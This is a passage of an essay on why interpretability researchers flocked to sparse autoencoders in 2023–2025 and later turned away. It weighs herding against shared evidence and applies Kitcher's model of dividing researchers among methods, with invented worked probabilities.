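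Unlike Banerjee's diners, researchers also publish their evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares people who see only earlier choices with people who also see the evidence behind them. Within each group, people end up acting alike, but the second group eventually settles on the right choice. SAE researchers were between these two groups. They could read one another's papers and often use one another's code, but it was far easier for a newcomer to see what a mentor worked on than to judge whether the mentor was right.

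### Four ways to tell the difference

Herding and shared evidence should leave somewhat different traces.

| | If people herded | If people shared good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons they gave | Popularity, famous names, a mentor's choice | Results, and a problem that SAEs might solve |
| When they joined | After others joined, without new results | After new results, with some starting independently |
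| What they worked on | Variations on earlier projects | Different uses, and serious tests of the method |
| How they left | Suddenly, after slight bad news | In step with the evidence |

The people who led the work gave technical reasons for it, and both Sharkey and the Gemma Scope team admitted doubts about the method. But agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the many excitable young people he was mentoring, and Potts remembers junior researchers who couldn't imagine another approach. Both were describing other people's motives after the method had disappointed. A newcomer's own account might not settle the matter either, because someone who chose SAEs to please a mentor would have learned the scientific case for them from that mentor and could give it as the reason.

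Two teams published almost simultaneously in 2023, so neither could have been copying the other's results. This suggests that both were responding to the same evidence. But Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a 2021 paper, with Yann LeCun of Facebook's AI laboratory as senior author, had already used these ideas. Facebook did not continue the work, and the method became popular only when Anthropic and a MATS team took it up. Prestige within the safety community may explain the difference, as may *Toy Models of Superposition*, which appeared between the 2021 and 2023 papers and gave people a reason to want such a tool.

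The timing of later arrivals is weaker evidence of whether they were herding. An SAE paper from Anthropic was both evidence that the method worked and a sign that Anthropic had chosen it, and everyone who joined after October 2023 could see both. Separating the two effects would require the same results from an unknown group.

Newcomers to SAEs added a great deal of information, including much of the evidence against the method, whereas people in an information cascade add none. But many researchers spent their time on small improvements to the design, and comparisons with simple methods came late.

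Nanda's account of his own taste suggests why. He has a background in mathematics and likes complex, elegant ideas, as do many others in the field, but he now thinks this taste often misleads. People with the same taste can all skip the same dull comparison without copying one another. When they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, as it is in a cascade.

Opinion of SAEs turned quickly. agarriga dates the change to Google DeepMind's March 2025 announcement, after which people said that SAEs didn't work and implied that agarriga should find another subject. The quick reversal fits a fragile cascade, in which people follow one another until new evidence turns them, but the announcement followed several negative studies, and people who think for themselves will also react together to strong public news. Sharkey's group had already left SAEs for theoretical reasons, when the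 method was still popular.

Research changed less than opinion did, and researchers kept releasing new SAEs and papers about them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch predict that conformity will persist like this when people gain directly from doing what others do. This kind of conformity becomes harder to break the longer it lasts, so shared tools may have kept people using SAEs after their enthusiasm had faded.

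Shared evidence better explains why people started working on SAEs in 2022 and 2023. Herding is more plausible for those who joined in 2024, especially through a mentor or a course, but nobody seems to have asked them what they would have studied if SAEs had been less popular.

### Interesting, cheap and well advertised

Nanda offers another explanation that doesn't depend on researchers copying each other. When 80,000 Hours asked why mechanistic interpretability attracts more enthusiasm than its results justify, he called it "an enormous nerd snipe", a puzzle that technical people find hard to resist. The work is also easy to start without much computing power. He thinks several of the field's researchers are good at marketing, while most people in AI safety are bad at it.

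One of his hobbies is promoting research, and he described how caveats get lost. He assumes that 95% of readers never get past the first post of a Twitter thread, so they miss anything he can't fit into 280 characters. People outside a field hear about the successes and easily conclude that researchers have the whole problem under control. Researchers are also biased, because most attempts in a young field fail and they favour projects on which they expect to make progress.

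Nanda was talking about the whole field, and his reasons apply to circuits and toy models too, so they don't explain why people chose SAEs in particular. But SAEs did have an extra advantage on each count. Their latents were often recognisable, small SAEs took little compute to train, and Golden Gate Claude was very good publicity.

Too many people can end up working on one subject even if nobody is herding, because each of them may independently find it appealing. Nanda sees a benefit in interpretability's appeal, because it drew in people who would not otherwise have worked on safety, possibly including him. But he also thinks that a bias towards one field leads to systematically bad use of resources.

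### How should 40 researchers divide themselves?

The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed that a community can divide its work badly even when each member judges the evidence correctly. In Kitcher (1990), *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, a group of chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork. All agree that X-rays are more promising, so each rationally chooses X-rays. Kitcher writes, "They are still working on the problem." A ruler who could assign the chemists to methods would have put some of them on the less promising one.

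A numerical example shows what the chemists are missing. Suppose that 40 researchers can work on either of two independent approaches. With n people, the first succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.9ⁿ) and the second with probability 0.3(1 − 0.9ⁿ). Kitcher uses curves of this shape, in which each extra person adds less than the one before. (To keep the algebra simple he assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. Here they can.)

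If all 40 work on the first approach, it succeeds with probability 0.59. If 25 work on the first and 15 on the second, the probabilities are 0.557 and 0.238, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.443 × 0.762, or 0.66.

| People on the first approach | People on the second | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 35 | 5 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 15 | 0.66 |
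| 20 | 20 | 0.65 |

The first five people to move to an alternative provide well over half of the possible gain. After that, the exact split hardly matters. Concentration does a field serious harm only when almost no one works on a promising alternative.

The best split in this example puts more than 60% of people on the leading approach, a larger share than any count of SAE papers found for 2024. But the field had more than one alternative to SAEs. With three alternatives, each like the second approach, the best split is 19 people on the leader and seven on each of the others, which gives the leader 48%, close to the top of the measured range. So the measured concentration would not have been excessive if SAEs had looked twice as promising as each of three rivals, but it could have been if they had looked only slightly better or had many more rivals. The probabilities in this example are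 invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The example also shows how sensible individual choices can lead to a bad allocation of researchers. Suppose 39 people are working on the first approach and none on the second. The last researcher would raise the chance that at least one approach succeeds by 1.2 percentage points if she started on the second, but by only 0.1 points if she joined the first. However, her own chance of being on a successful team is 59% if she joins the first and 3% if she works alone on the second, so she will join the first if she simply wants to use a method that works.

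Ambition can correct this. Kitcher imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize, which goes to a random member of a successful team. If all 40 chemists work on the first approach, each has a chance of 0.59/40, or about 1.5%, of winning. A chemist who works alone on the second approach has a 3% chance, so one switches, and others follow until the split is 30 to 10, which is nearly as good as the best one. The philosopher Michael Strevens extends the idea to the custom of giving all the credit to whoever discovers something first. He argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this custom distributes effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society.

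That incentive was probably weak for newcomers in 2024, because an improved SAE could earn them a paper even if SAEs never achieved their larger purpose. Having many other researchers working on SAEs made it harder to be first with a result, but those researchers also supplied benchmarks, software and an interested audience. The reward for joining therefore did not shrink as it would have if everyone were splitting a single prize.

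Some methods also need several people before they produce anything. One person who switches to such a method alone achieves little, so even Kitcher's prize-seekers may stay with the popular one. His remedy is a laboratory director who moves a whole group at once. Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq did roughly this by working together on parameter decomposition, which a lone student could hardly have developed. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that moving scientists between methods is difficult, so a community has to plan its training and recruitment well.

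MATS could do some of that planning. Rocket and colleagues explain that a mentor's value to the programme depended on which other mentors it had already chosen, as it would for Kitcher's ruler. But they also describe their approach as "greedy", meaning that they tried to make the next cohort as good as possible and did little planning for later ones. This let them balance subjects within a cohort, but made them less likely to notice one method growing over several years.

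### When should a field give up on an idea?

Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, argues that variety should also last long enough to keep people from discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that they never agree. Limiting the information people receive can preserve variety, as can strong initial opinions, but the two together preserve it for too long.

Peptic ulcer research is a common example of a field nearly abandoning an idea that later proved right. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) recounts how early evidence persuaded most researchers that bacteria did not cause ulcers, and work on the bacterial explanation almost disappeared. People usually blame one large study by the gastroenterologist Palmer, which found no bacteria in the stomach. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines that account, so even in this famous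 case historians have had to ask again why the field dropped the idea.

In 2024, SAEs might have taken people from alternatives that needed more time. After March 2025, the danger was that too many people would leave SAEs before anyone knew whether their faults could be fixed. Smith and colleagues wrote that it was extremely hard to tell fixable faults from fundamental ones. They were encouraged that the Matryoshka SAE greatly reduces feature absorption with only a modest change to the training objective. This is a good reason for some people to keep working on SAEs, though it doesn't require a large share of the field to do so.

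### Was it a good bet at the time?

SAEs did worse than their supporters had hoped, but a reasonable bet can fail. In the example with 40 researchers, the leading approach fails at least 40% of the time however many people work on it. Judging the choice fairly means looking at what people knew when they made it. In late 2023, SAEs were a promising way around an obstacle that was slowing much of the field, and they required few resources.

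Smith and colleagues argue that the investment in SAEs was justified because SAEs might have transformed everything else the field wanted to do. Nanda similarly says of his own choice that SAEs were worth a lot of effort in case they turned out to be a game changer. Suppose that a breakthrough is worth 20 units, a merely useful tool is worth 1, and the best alternative is reliably worth 2. If SAEs have a 10% chance of being a breakthrough, they are worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 on average and are the better choice. If later evidence cuts that chance to 2%, they are worth 1.38 and the alternative is better. So it could have been right to choose SAEs in 2023 and then leave them in 2025.

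This defence comes from people who had made the bet, and it depends on how likely a breakthrough looked in 2023. It is stronger for the first researchers than for later ones. The possibility of a breakthrough justified serious work on SAEs, but by mid-2024 three large laboratories were already working on them, so another small team added much less to the chance of success.

The lack of early tests is harder to defend. People who bet on a long shot should want to know as soon as possible whether it is still worth pursuing. Using the invented numbers above, suppose the chance that SAEs succeed has fallen to 2%, but nobody has yet made the comparison that would show this. Someone who then spends another year on SAEs loses about a third of what that year's work could have been worth. The comparisons with probes and prompting took few resources compared with training SAEs.

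Testing too early also has a drawback. Nanda notes that techniques that become excellent often start much worse than established ones that people have already put a lot of work into. Researchers could have compared SAEs with probes at the start of 2024, but supporters could have blamed a poor result on the small, crude SAEs of the time. The SAEs that Google DeepMind tested came from Gemma Scope, which it released only in July 2024. A poor result that was hard to dismiss could perhaps have come that autumn, about six months before the announcement that changed people's minds.
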